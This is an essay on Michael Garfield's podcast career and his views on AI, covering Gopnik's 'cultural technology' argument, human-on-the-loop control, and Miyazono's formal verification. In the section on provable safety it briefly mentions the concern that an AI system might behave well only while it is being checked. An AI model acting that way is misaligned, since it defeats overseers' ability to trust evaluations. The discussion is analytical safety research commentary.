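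Someone looking for the highest hill in thick fog who only ever walks uphill will stop on the first hilltop, because every step from there leads down. Programmers avoid this problem with simulated annealing, named after the process of heating metal and cooling it slowly. The program starts at a high temperature, where it often accepts steps that make things worse, and accepts fewer of them as it cools. In the standard version, it accepts a step that is worse by d with probability e^(−d/T), where T is the temperature. If d is 1, the probability is 61 percent at a temperature of 2 and less than 1 percent at 0.2. Gopnik argued that childhood is the hot phase, and that distractibility and poor planning, which look like faults when children are judged as small adults, help them search widely.

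In one experiment they discussed, people placed blocks on a machine. Some blocks brought rewards and others brought losses. After a single loss, adults assumed the obvious rule and avoided the losing blocks, so they never saw the evidence that the real rule was more complicated. Preschoolers kept trying all the blocks. Researchers call the adults' mistake a learning trap, in which avoiding a mistake also means missing the information that would correct it.

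Gopnik didn't conclude that adults should behave like children. Someone has to find the food, and she said nobody would want to live in a world run by four-year-olds. Childhood also isn't the only solution. Honeybee scouts explore while other bees feed them, and octopuses are clever even though they live for about a year and have hardly any childhood. She said the field still needed models of which environments favour which arrangement.

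Garfield then asked about AI. Gopnik thought it was a mistake to debate whether ChatGPT was an intelligent agent. She called it a "cultural technology", like writing, print or the library, which lets people use what others have learned. In her view, language models drew on what millions of people already knew and did not find things out for themselves. That last claim is out of date, because language models now carry out long tasks on computers and have proved theorems that no human had proved. Gopnik still defended the broader comparison in October 2025, in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*.

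Her historical examples are more convincing, because they concern what societies do with a new medium. Cheap printing in the eighteenth century spread democratic ideas but also a great deal of libel and obscenity, and people had to invent editors and newspapers to sort one from the other. Electric wiring burned down houses until insurers insisted on circuit breakers. Drawing on Matthew Jackson's research, Garfield suggested a circuit breaker for social media that would limit how many times people can share a post, which would reduce misinformation without censorship.

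Gopnik also connected her work on caregiving to alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Parents have to give a child structure without taking away its independence, and she thought people building autonomous machines would face a similar problem. She offered the comparison as a research question. It has a gap, since human children are born with an evolved need for attachment and a machine may have nothing like it.

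### Garfield's own view of AI in 2023

By the farewell episode, Garfield had begun to treat AI as one of the large systems that people create together and that then constrain them. He drew on the SFI researcher Jessica Flack, who studied how macaques' attempts to understand one another create a social order that shapes what each monkey does. Garfield said that people similarly deal with the social contract more than with each other. He thought most people feared AI because it was "increasingly determining the plays that are available to us", which undermined the modern belief that individuals decide the course of their own lives.

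This is a better account of lost control than the usual one about a machine that disobeys. A person can approve every decision and still have little freedom if software has already chosen the options. But Garfield gave no example, and institutions have always limited people's choices, so he needed to show what AI adds. Krakauer offered a possible answer. He said that the parts of a brain are much simpler than the whole, but that people are now building systems whose parts are at least as sophisticated as the whole, and scientists have little experience with those.

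Garfield also liked the statistician Cosma Shalizi's argument that the singularity had already happened as the industrial revolution, which was complete by the end of 1918 and produced inhuman powers, including corporations. When Garfield raised this with the astrophysicist Caleb Scharf in episode 90, Scharf agreed that it might be a better reference point. He also described the growing burden of the "dataome", all the information people store outside their bodies, and estimated that running it already took as much energy as the metabolism of about 700 million people.

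Garfield's most specific worry was biological. He said people were seriously concerned that systems like ChatGPT might create organisms that "reshape the biosphere", either by gaining access to genetics laboratories or by helping people who had it. Laboratories can guard against the first danger by keeping equipment off networks, but the second also requires checks on people and what they order. Garfield didn't estimate how likely either was. He grouped them with the revival of extinct species and the possibility that Covid-19 had escaped from a laboratory, as cases of connecting things that might have been better kept apart.

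Earlier in the same conversation, while discussing bank failures and broken supply chains, he had argued for "air gaps" and isolated reserves as a remedy, so that one failure doesn't bring down everything else. He compared the risk to Jurassic Park, where John Hammond automates the whole park and loses it all at once.

### Krakauer's criticisms

At the end of the series, Krakauer used Gopnik's terms to praise Garfield as a "high temperature mind" that constantly looks for connections, adding that "some are real, some are not so real from my point of view". He thought SFI needed such a person anyway, because without one it would have left whole areas unexplored.

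Garfield gave no examples of unreal connections, but the show probably contains one. He told Scharf that human brains had shrunk over the past 50,000 years, and compared this to jaws shrinking after people began to use forks, as though culture had taken over some of the brain's work. Scharf pointed out that brain size is a poor measure of intelligence. Earlier humans might have needed larger brains because of the climate or a more physical life. Garfield's comparison was interesting, but he had not ruled out other causes.

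Simon DeDeo, an earlier guest, had explained that this matters because people value both simple explanations and ones that tie many facts together. As Garfield summed it up, the talent for finding connections that produces great theories can lead to conspiracy thinking if simplicity doesn't keep it in check. The search for connections needs a limit, just as annealing works only if the search eventually cools.

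The other criticism came when Garfield called complexity science one group of techniques among many, which people should hold in "ecological balance" with the rest. Krakauer said he bristled at this and argued that physics isn't calculus, and that a field is defined by the part of the world it studies, while its methods keep changing. Garfield replied, "Totally fair," but maintained that people need both quantitative and qualitative approaches.

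Krakauer was right about the definition, but Garfield's practical point doesn't depend on it. Even if complexity science covers every society on Earth, a model of how a technology spreads can't be used to decide whether people should want it. However, Garfield went straight on to ChatGPT and synthetic organisms in his reply, and never explained what a qualitative approach would contribute there.

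### Departure and later seasons

Garfield left SFI before listeners heard this exchange. In *Leaving SFI for Even Bigger Projects* (2023), a newsletter dated 5 April, he wrote that he had finished the previous Friday, 31 March. He said the choice had not been easy, but he wanted to turn what he had learned into "grown-up" projects, and he announced a book and a book club on *Jurassic Park*. SFI released the farewell episode, number 106, on 30 June.

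The podcast returned in January 2024. Its episode list shows short seasons on a single theme, with two hosts and a separate producer, in place of Garfield's long individual interviews. Abha Eli Phoboo and the SFI researcher Chris Kempes presented six episodes on the physics of life. That September, Phoboo began a second six-episode season, *The Nature of Intelligence*, with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whose book on AI Garfield had discussed while he was still making the show. Gopnik returned as a guest in the season's first episode, which opens with the question of whether the Berkeley library is smarter than she is.

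## Humans On The Loop and the move into AI

After leaving SFI in the spring of 2023, Garfield went to work for people building AI. The Long Now Foundation has listed him as its Community Manager, without dates. Garfield leaves that job out of his career summary, which says he joined a venture spun out of Mozilla in 2023.

Garfield launched his present project with the 2024 essay *Introducing Humans On The Loop*, which calls it a non-profit in one place and a start-up in others. Its founders hoped that making AI models would become as common as writing, and that people would run their own models offline. Garfield's first task was to read the history of personal computers and the internet and work out what five organisations had in common in their best years. These were Bell Labs, where the transistor originated; ARPA, the American defence agency that funded the internet's forerunner; the computing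 laboratory Xerox PARC; the animation studio Pixar; and SFI.

Three months of notes became a handbook of more than eighty pages. The company planned to give it away but never released it, partly, Garfield writes, because "innovation for its own sake tends to make a lot of monsters". The method also had a weakness. Five celebrated organisations may share many habits, but nobody can tell which ones mattered without studying failed laboratories too.

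The company then asked him, "How can wisdom keep pace with power?" He thought this question was more important because fewer people are paid to ask it. He told his colleagues that having a baby is not enough and someone must also raise it, an image close to Gopnik's comparison of alignment with caregiving. By his account, pitch decks and other urgent business took priority over the question. He was also helping to run a five-week course on ethics and AI, and was close to burnout. He decided to leave, reasoning that invention already had plenty of momentum and that he would be more useful helping people steer.

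In February 2024 he pitched Humans On The Loop to the O'Shaughnessy Fellowship. He reached the last thirty of 5,299 applicants and received a grant, but not the fellowship. The Cosmos Institute, which funds work on AI and philosophy, gave him a fellowship, and Hollyhock lists another at Arizona State University. Future Fossils took the new project's name, apparently gradually. One podcast directory numbers an episode from 29 October 2024 as 229, following the old system. By June 2025, Garfield was numbering episodes as part of a second season.

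### In, on and out of the loop

The name "Humans On The Loop" comes from *Losing Humanity* (2012), a Human Rights Watch report by the human rights lawyer Bonnie Docherty that sorts robotic weapons into three categories by how much control people have over them. Garfield applied these categories to life in general.

| Position of the human | Human Rights Watch on weapons | Garfield on life in general |
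|---|---|---|
| In the loop | The robot can select a target but uses force only on a human command | A rare extreme, since nobody has complete control |
| On the loop | The robot selects targets and uses force, and an operator can override it | The ordinary human condition |
| Out of the loop | The robot selects targets and uses force with no human input | A "fairy story", since people made choices somewhere earlier |

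Garfield argues that people arrive late in a world already shaped by other choices. Nobody picks their parents or their body, and hardly anyone can control their heart rate. A president can veto laws but doesn't write the legislation for every county. Technology is similar. Far more people use any tool than make it, and its makers can't foresee every use, which he had already concluded from exaptation.

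Several of his examples don't fit the category, though. Human Rights Watch puts a person on the loop only if that person can override the machine. Someone who can't slow their own heartbeat can't override it, and people usually sneeze before they can stop themselves. By Human Rights Watch's definitions, these people are out of the loop. Garfield has merged living within limits that one did not choose with being able to stop a particular action.

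For weapons, the second condition matters most, and it depends on time. Suppose one operator supervises twenty drones, each of which selects a target every ten minutes, so that a new target comes up every thirty seconds on average. If the operator needs two minutes to check whether a target is a soldier or a civilian, three targets out of four go unchecked. The operator's veto button then does not protect most of the people in danger. Human Rights Watch anticipated this problem by classing some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous, "because the supervision is so limited". *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a later memorandum by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC), focused mainly on the quality of control.

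A reader commented under the launch essay that "a core part of wisdom is *slowing down*", and that the difficulty is doing so when companies are racing one another. A company that pauses alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. There is no record of a reply from Garfield. In the essay, he had praised people who help "speed-freak startup folks" slow down and take more care, so he probably agreed about individuals. But many vetoes are useless without more time, and he proposed nothing that would slow a whole industry.

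The wider use of the phrase works better for responsibility. Garfield cites the Random Darknet Shopper, a program that an art collective ran on an illegal online market. It bought ten ecstasy pills and had them posted to a gallery. He says a program can't be held responsible for that, so someone else must be. Later in the essay, he says nobody can reasonably blame an inventor when someone else turns the invention into a weapon. The two statements are consistent if responsibility depends on what a person could have foreseen. Artists who let a program shop on a drug market can expect it to buy drugs, but a bell-founder can hardly expect an army to melt the bell down for cannon. Garfield does not make this distinction, and his project needs it, because "people made choices somewhere earlier" applies equally to everyone involved.

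The project's fundraising page again blurs the distinction between "on the loop" and "in the loop" with its promise to keep humans "on the loop and at the wheel". A driver at the wheel makes each choice, as a human in the loop does.

### What the No Free Lunch theorems prove

Garfield also argues in the launch essay that AI can't learn from "raw" data free of anyone's point of view. He cites the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini on bias in data and says mathematics supports the point. One of his two examples is David Wolpert's No Free Lunch theorems, which concern how well learning methods do on cases they have not seen.

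As a small illustration, a program has learned from some examples and must now answer yes or no in two new cases. There are four possible pairs of right answers, and the theorem assumes that all four are equally likely, whatever the program saw before.

| Right answers | Score if the program says yes, yes | Score if it says yes, no |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 2 | 1 |
| yes, no | 1 | 2 |
| no, yes | 1 | 0 |
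| no, no | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

Every other rule also averages one right answer out of two, so even the most sophisticated learner does no better than a coin flip. This changes when the world has some regularity. If "yes, yes" is right 70 percent of the time and each of the other three pairs is right 10 percent of the time, a program that always says yes averages 1.6 right answers, while one that always says no averages 0.4.

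The theorems therefore show that a learner needs assumptions and does well when they match the world. This counts against the idea of AI without theory. But "bias" in this sense means any preference for some patterns over others, including the useful preference for patterns that have held before. It differs from prejudice in a collection of photographs or job applications, which researchers have to find by testing, as Buolamwini did with face-analysis software. The theorems also don't imply that all points of view are equally good, since some assumptions predict much better than others.

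Garfield's other example, Gödel's incompleteness theorem, is less relevant. Gödel showed that if a set of axioms is consistent, rich enough for arithmetic, and can be listed by a computer, then some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from it. This is a limit on proof and has no bearing on whether a data set is fair.

### Evan Miyazono and provable safety

Garfield took up alignment most directly in *Design for Provably Safe AI with Evan Miyazono*, a 69-minute episode he released on 24 June 2025. Miyazono, who has a doctorate in applied physics, runs the non-profit Atlas Computing. He wanted AI systems to deliver work that people can check by proof, with intermediate results they can review.

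The technique is formal verification. In *Set Laws AI Must Prove It's Following*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, Miyazono (2025) explained that it needs a formal specification, which sets out exactly what a program must do, and a proof that the program does it. The proof covers every possible input, so it gives assurance that testing can't. A program that reads a single 64-bit number has about 18 quintillion possible inputs, and trying them all would take some 585 years at a billion tests per second.

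Suppose a hospital pump must never deliver more than 5 millilitres of a drug per hour. An engineer writes this limit as a formula. An AI system then writes the pump's software and a proof that no input can make it exceed the limit, and a small, separate program checks each step of the proof. Kleppmann (2025) pointed out in *Prediction* that it hardly matters if the AI writes nonsense, because the checker rejects a bad proof and the AI has to try again. Engineers can use the software without understanding the AI that wrote it.

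This appealed to Garfield. In his introduction to the episode, he borrowed a definition of games as having meaningful decisions, uncertain outcomes and measurable feedback. He thought most work on alignment was meant to protect people's decisions by eliminating uncertainty, which he considered hopeless. "It's futile to encode our values into systems we can't understand," he wrote. He thought people should instead judge what the systems produce, divide the process into stages with a review at each, and leave it to the humanities to identify which decisions are meaningful.

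He is unfair to alignment research here. Developers already train language models partly by scoring their outputs, without understanding how the models work inside. Many alignment researchers want to look inside because scores can mislead, for instance when a system behaves well only while someone is checking. A proof avoids that problem for software like the pump's, since it holds whether or not anyone is checking. Nobody can write such a proof for a model's advice to a lonely teenager, because there is no formal definition of good advice.

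The main objection to provable safety is that software can meet its specification and still cause harm. A pump that never delivers anything also satisfies the engineer's formula, so the engineer must add a minimum dose. Even then, if a nurse loads a bag at ten times the labelled strength, the software will deliver an overdose exactly as specified. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes this as a gap between the specification and the world. It recommends treating verification as one layer of defence among several, partly because attackers can also use side channels, such as the time a computation takes.

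Garfield had already made a general version of this objection. If nobody can foresee every use of a tool, as he argued in the launch essay, nobody can write a specification that rules out every harmful use. Some dangers are also not properties of a program, which can meet its specification perfectly and still put thousands of people out of work. Miyazono himself named economic disruption among the neglected risks of AI on The Blockchain Socialist's podcast *The Intelligence Curse w/ Evan Miyazono*. The episode's reading list includes a paper by the physicist Max Tegmark whose title calls provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI", meaning AI with general, human-level abilities. Garfield's case for dividing the problem into manageable pieces is more modest than that claim and easier to defend.

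Since that conversation, writing the proofs has become much easier. Miyazono had complained in his talk that too few specialists could do the work, and Atlas Computing's *The Opportunity for AI and Formal Verification* said that cost had confined the method to the simplest or most critical parts of systems. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, by the formal methods company Galois, reports that AI has since helped solve long-standing problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and translated Fields Medal-winning proofs into Lean, a language that lets computers check them. Galois concludes that verification can now spread well beyond specialists.

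Even when proofs are easy to produce, people still have to choose what to prove. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* is more cautious than Galois and predicts that better AI will remove many of the practical barriers, but not all. The field's ambitions have also narrowed in places. *Can we secure AI with formal methods?* (2025) explains why a newsletter on guaranteed-safe AI had turned by the end of that year to the more limited goal of securing AI systems against attack.

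Atlas Computing has changed course too. In an interview with Haimes, *Mapping Civilization's Resilience Gaps w/ Dr. Evan Miyazono*, Miyazono discussed why it moved from formal methods research to "field strategy", which means identifying important problems and finding the people best placed to solve them. The move is not evidence that verification failed. But the organisation, which Garfield presented as doing alignment right, now works on deciding which problems deserve effort, and no proof checker can settle that.

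### Where the machine ends

Garfield's essays from the same period are less about how to control AI than about what people think it is. In a talk in Santa Fe in December 2024, he proposed that language models could show people many pictures of the same data, so that they would stop fighting over which one was right. In *What Is "Being More Than A Machine"?*, Garfield (2025) applied this pluralism to machines.

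People were arguing over whether chatbots are sentient beings or programs that parrot their training data. Garfield thought both sides wrongly assumed that one description must be correct. He followed the biologist Michael Levin, who argues that no living thing or machine is identical to anyone's model of it. As a student, Garfield had refused to defend any single definition of a species in front of his class, because every definition fails for some organisms. He now suggested asking when, and for whom, a description is useful. For example, an employee might learn something from imagining themselves as a tool their company uses.

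The comparison with species works for many disputes about words, but less well for sentience. Biologists can use one definition of species for fossils and another for living birds without contradiction. But Garfield himself warns of atrocities when people treat something as sentient when it isn't, or as an object when it is sentient. Those are mistakes only if there is a fact about whether the thing is sentient. If a system can suffer, that remains true however its owner finds it useful to describe it.

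One reader attacked the essay on political grounds, arguing that efforts to erase the line between life and machinery serve the technology industry's interests. The reader wanted people to work out exactly where living things and machines are alike and where they differ. That seems better than dropping the distinction, and Garfield could do this without giving up his pluralism.

He returned to the subject on 22 June 2026 in *How to Watch Spielberg's A.I., 25 Years Later*, an essay about Steven Spielberg's film *A.I.*, whose hero is a robot boy. He began with the scene in *2001: A Space Odyssey* in which an astronaut dismantles the murderous computer HAL. As HAL loses its mind and says it is afraid, the audience's terror turns to pity. Such reversals led Garfield to ask why people are attached to a strict division between human and machine. But that pity is evidence only of how the audience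 feels. A screenwriter wrote HAL's lines and an actor spoke them, and a language model trained on human writing can produce similar lines whether or not it feels anything. Garfield's remark that "if you feel inauthentic, you are having an authentic feeling" doesn't show that the robot boy feels anything either, because it assumes the feeling in question.

The most practical of the essays is Garfield (2026), *Wendell Berry is a Prophet*, about an American poet and farmer who still refuses to use email. Garfield writes that Berry judges each tool in its setting, asking how well the tool suits the work, how well the work suits the need, and how well the need suits the health of the whole community. In Garfield's view, this differs from rejecting everything invented after one's birth, which is following an algorithm, a rule that anyone could apply mechanically.

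Applied to AI, these questions cover more than performance. A hospital might buy a program that writes up doctors' notes quickly and accurately, so the tool suits the work. But whether the work suits the need depends on whether the notes help the next doctor or mainly help the hospital send bills. If they mainly serve billing, a faster program will produce more paperwork and no better care. Berry also separates the costs an enterprise counts from the burdens it leaves to everyone else, which here would include patients' lost time. His method is harder to use at a distance. He could answer for one farm he knew well, but the developer of a language model would have to answer for millions of workplaces it will never see.

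Berry wrote that "human control on any grand scale is impossible", and Garfield agrees. But near the end of the essay he asks whether any artificial superintelligence "worth its name" would have to be at least as principled as Berry. This makes good judgement part of the definition of intelligence. A system could be extremely capable at science, persuasion and war without caring about the health of a community, and refusing to call it superintelligent would not make it less dangerous. Someone would have to give it Berry's principles, or something like them, a task Garfield had called futile eight months earlier.

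Garfield has written little about what governments should do. His launch essay mentions regulation once, alongside markets, as one of the limits that shape what people invent. His newsletter's archive for February to June 2026 has no titles about AI law or catastrophic risk, though it includes conversations on trustworthy institutions and keeping human agency. The closest thing to a political position in the archive is the subtitle of an April episode with Mathew Mytka, "Tech ethics reform is cooked — it's time to compost the Leviathan."
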